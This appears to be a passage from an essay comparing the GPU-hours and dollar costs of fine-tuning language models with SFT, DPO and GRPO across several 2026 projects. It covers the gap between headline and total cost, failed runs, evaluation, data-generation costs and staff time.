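Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, give the GPU-hours for each stage of training Qwen3-8B to reason in Cantonese. They started from a version with extra Cantonese pretraining and tested it mostly on multiple-choice questions:

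| Stage | GPU-hours | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | – | 69.5 |
| SFT | 47 | 49.0 |
| DPO | 14 | 59.2 |
| GRPO | 441 | 62.8 |

SFT made the model much worse. A quarter of the SFT examples had no reasoning, and the model then skipped its reasoning in 64.5 per cent of answers. After another 455 GPU-hours of DPO and GRPO, its score was still 6.7 points below the starting model's. The final model reasons in Cantonese, which the starting model did not do, but the test does not measure this.

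DPO took only 14 GPU-hours, partly because it used just 12,204 pairs. To build them, Cheng and colleagues generated four answers to each of 60,850 prompts and had a commercial model judge them all, but the 14 GPU-hours exclude this generation and judging. In GRPO, generation took 37 per cent of the time in a short first stage on school mathematics, less than in any of the earlier profiles. It took 81 per cent in the second stage, where answers could be four times as long.

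### Projects without reinforcement learning

In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models to fill gaps in code without inventing functions or variables. SFT raised the 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score by 18.8 points. ORPO, a preference method that doesn't use a reference model, did about as well, but DPO collapsed when trained on the same preference pairs.

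An average SFT run took about an hour on eight H100s. The whole project took about 1,100 H100-hours, including discarded runs. Of its 554 jobs, 427 were completed evaluations and 35 were completed training runs.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for recognising unsafe prompts. The project used 109 billed GPU-hours on rented RTX 4090s, which cost $88.60. The main experiment took 45.1 of those hours.

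*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports three rounds of preference training, with the model generating new answers before each. Generation and training took 27 to 36 hours on four A100s. The project also made about 128,000 calls to GPT-4o to write and rate answers.

### The same projects at one price

The table prices every GPU-hour at $1.79, a rental price for an 80 GB A100 on 16 August 2026 reported in *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The table's GPU-hours for the full-parameter GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026), are scaled up from a 100-step test.

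| Project | Training | GPU | GPU-hours | At $1.79 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tina*, best checkpoint | GRPO, LoRA, 1.5B | L40S | 9 | $16 |
| *Tina*, everything | | L40S | 798 | $1,428 |
| Khan and colleagues, one run | GRPO, LoRA, up to 1.5B | A40 | 24 | $43 |
| Siri, minimum | Mid-training and SFT only, 1B | A100 | 2,500 | $4,475 |
| Cheng and colleagues | SFT, 8B | NVIDIA | 47 | $84 |
| | DPO, 8B | H100 | 14 | $25 |
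| | GRPO, 8B | H100 | 441 | $789 |
| *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* | GRPO, full, 7B | H200 | 152 | $272 |
| Erfanian and colleagues, average run | SFT, full, mostly 3B and 7B | H100 | 8 | $14 |
| Erfanian and colleagues, everything | SFT, DPO and ORPO | H100 | 1,100 | $1,969 |
| *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, everything | SFT, LoRA and full | RTX 4090 | 109 | $195 |
| *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* | Three rounds of preference training | A100 | 108–144 | $193–258 |

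Using a single hourly price removes differences between rental rates, but not between GPUs. The price is too high for the A40, which Khan and colleagues priced at $0.30 per hour, and too low for the H200, which Luo and colleagues list at $4.00. The full GRPO run would actually cost about $607.

The provider can affect the price even more than the type of GPU. *AlphaLab* (2026), a report on AI agents that run experiments, gives $2 to $3 per hour for an H100 in April 2026. *AquiLLM* (2026) reports $6.98 per hour for one on Microsoft's Azure in September. The 441 hours of GRPO on Qwen3-8B would cost $880 to $1,320 at the lower rates and $3,080 on Azure.

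### From the headline to the total

Some projects disclose enough to compare their headline cost with their total cost. The ratio depends mostly on what counts as the headline cost. The table also includes *DeepLoop* (2026), a pretraining project with small models, because it reports its unpublished experiments separately.

| Project | Headline | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erfanian and colleagues | Average SFT run, 8 GPU-hours | 1,100 GPU-hours | 140 |
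| *Tina* | Best checkpoint, $9 | $798 | 89 |
| *Tina* | Full run with evaluation, $31 | $798 | 26 |
| *Tina* | Five main models, $275 | $798 | 2.9 |
| *DeepLoop* | Reported experiments, 3,700 GPU-hours | 10,700 GPU-hours | 2.9 |
| *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | Main experiment, 45.1 GPU-hours | 109 GPU-hours | 2.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues, GRPO at 8B and 30B | Successful runs, 1,697 GPU-hours | 2,472 GPU-hours | 1.5 |

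Whole projects use 1.5 to 2.9 times as much compute as their main experiments, and 26 to 140 times as much as a single run. Chaudhry's Qwen3-4B trial, for example, used 252.7 GPU-hours in total, while one GRPO run took about 9.

A lab that wants one good model does not need most of the experiments in a research paper. If it has a recipe that already works, the closest guide is Tina's $31, which is 3.4 times its headline figure. A new task can require far more. In the study of human decisions, 2,500 hours of pilot and control runs brought the total to nearly nine times the headline figure. For a proven recipe, I would budget three times the cost of a single run, and for a new task about ten times, though each multiple is based on only one project.

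### What the headline leaves out

Tuning costs less when a project can reuse another team's settings. Wang, Asilis and colleagues took most of theirs from two earlier projects, so the only tuning in their $798 was small tests of the learning rate ($15) and adapter rank ($30).

Failed runs can use a lot of compute when the failure is hard to spot. Cheng and colleagues lost about 775 GPU-hours to three failed GRPO attempts on a 30-billion-parameter model. One attempt reached a higher validation reward than the run that eventually succeeded, but its answers had become much less varied. Another ran out of memory after two steps. Most failures are more like this second one, which was easy to spot and used little compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), an audit of the Moshi speech model, counted 1,472 failed runs, which together used about a tenth of the development compute.

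Running time grows in proportion to the number of seeds. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, running two of the settings with ten seeds each took 22 of the main experiment's 45 hours.

Evaluation accounted for 36 per cent of Tina's total cost and about 45 per cent of the GPU time used by Erfanian and colleagues. Its share is larger when training runs are short, because testing a model of a given size takes the same time however long it was trained.

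GPU-hours often exclude the cost of generating data. Erfanian and colleagues sent commercial models about 2.5 million requests of roughly 4,000 input tokens each. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, the input alone would cost $10,000, five times the GPU cost in the table. For the three rounds of preference training, 128,000 calls at an assumed one cent each would cost $1,280, also at least five times the GPU cost, and human labels would cost far more.

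None of these totals includes staff time. At an assumed $50 per hour, six hours of work costs more than Tina's five main models, and four weeks costs $8,000. AI agents can do some of this work. In *AlphaLab*, they planned and ran about 50 experiments at a time for $3 to $4 each in model fees, plus GPU time.

### Why published projects look cheap

A cheap run that works makes a good paper, while one that fails usually goes unreported. If a run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a lab that keeps trying will spend an average of

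$$\frac{c}{p}$$

per success, but the published price will be $c$. Khan and colleagues are useful here because they reported their failures. Only one of their five models clearly improved on the competition tests, so a success cost about $36 rather than $7.20, even for a lab that already knew which adapter rank to use. All 15 combinations of model and rank cost up to $108.

Conferences use checklists, such as the one reproduced in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), to ask authors whether a project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. The answers can be rough. That paper's figure of 150 GPU-hours for the original runs is an estimate, because no one had kept the timings.

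Published projects also benefit from what other developers have already spent. Tina's starting model scored 82.6 per cent on MATH500 before the team trained it. DeepSeek had made that model by taking a Qwen model pretrained heavily on mathematics and fine-tuning it on solutions from the much larger R1. GRPO learns from a model's correct answers, and other companies had paid for the training that let Tina's model produce them from the start. Siri, by contrast, started with a model that solved 2 per cent of GSM8K problems, and mid-trained it for about 2,300 GPU-hours before SFT or reinforcement learning.

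Pretraining costs more still. Luo and colleagues pretrained a 2-billion-parameter model for $6,900, which they present as unusually cheap, and estimate that Llama-3.2-3B cost over $1.5 million. The $6,900 covers only the final pretraining run, not data preparation, trial experiments, failed runs, evaluation or labour.
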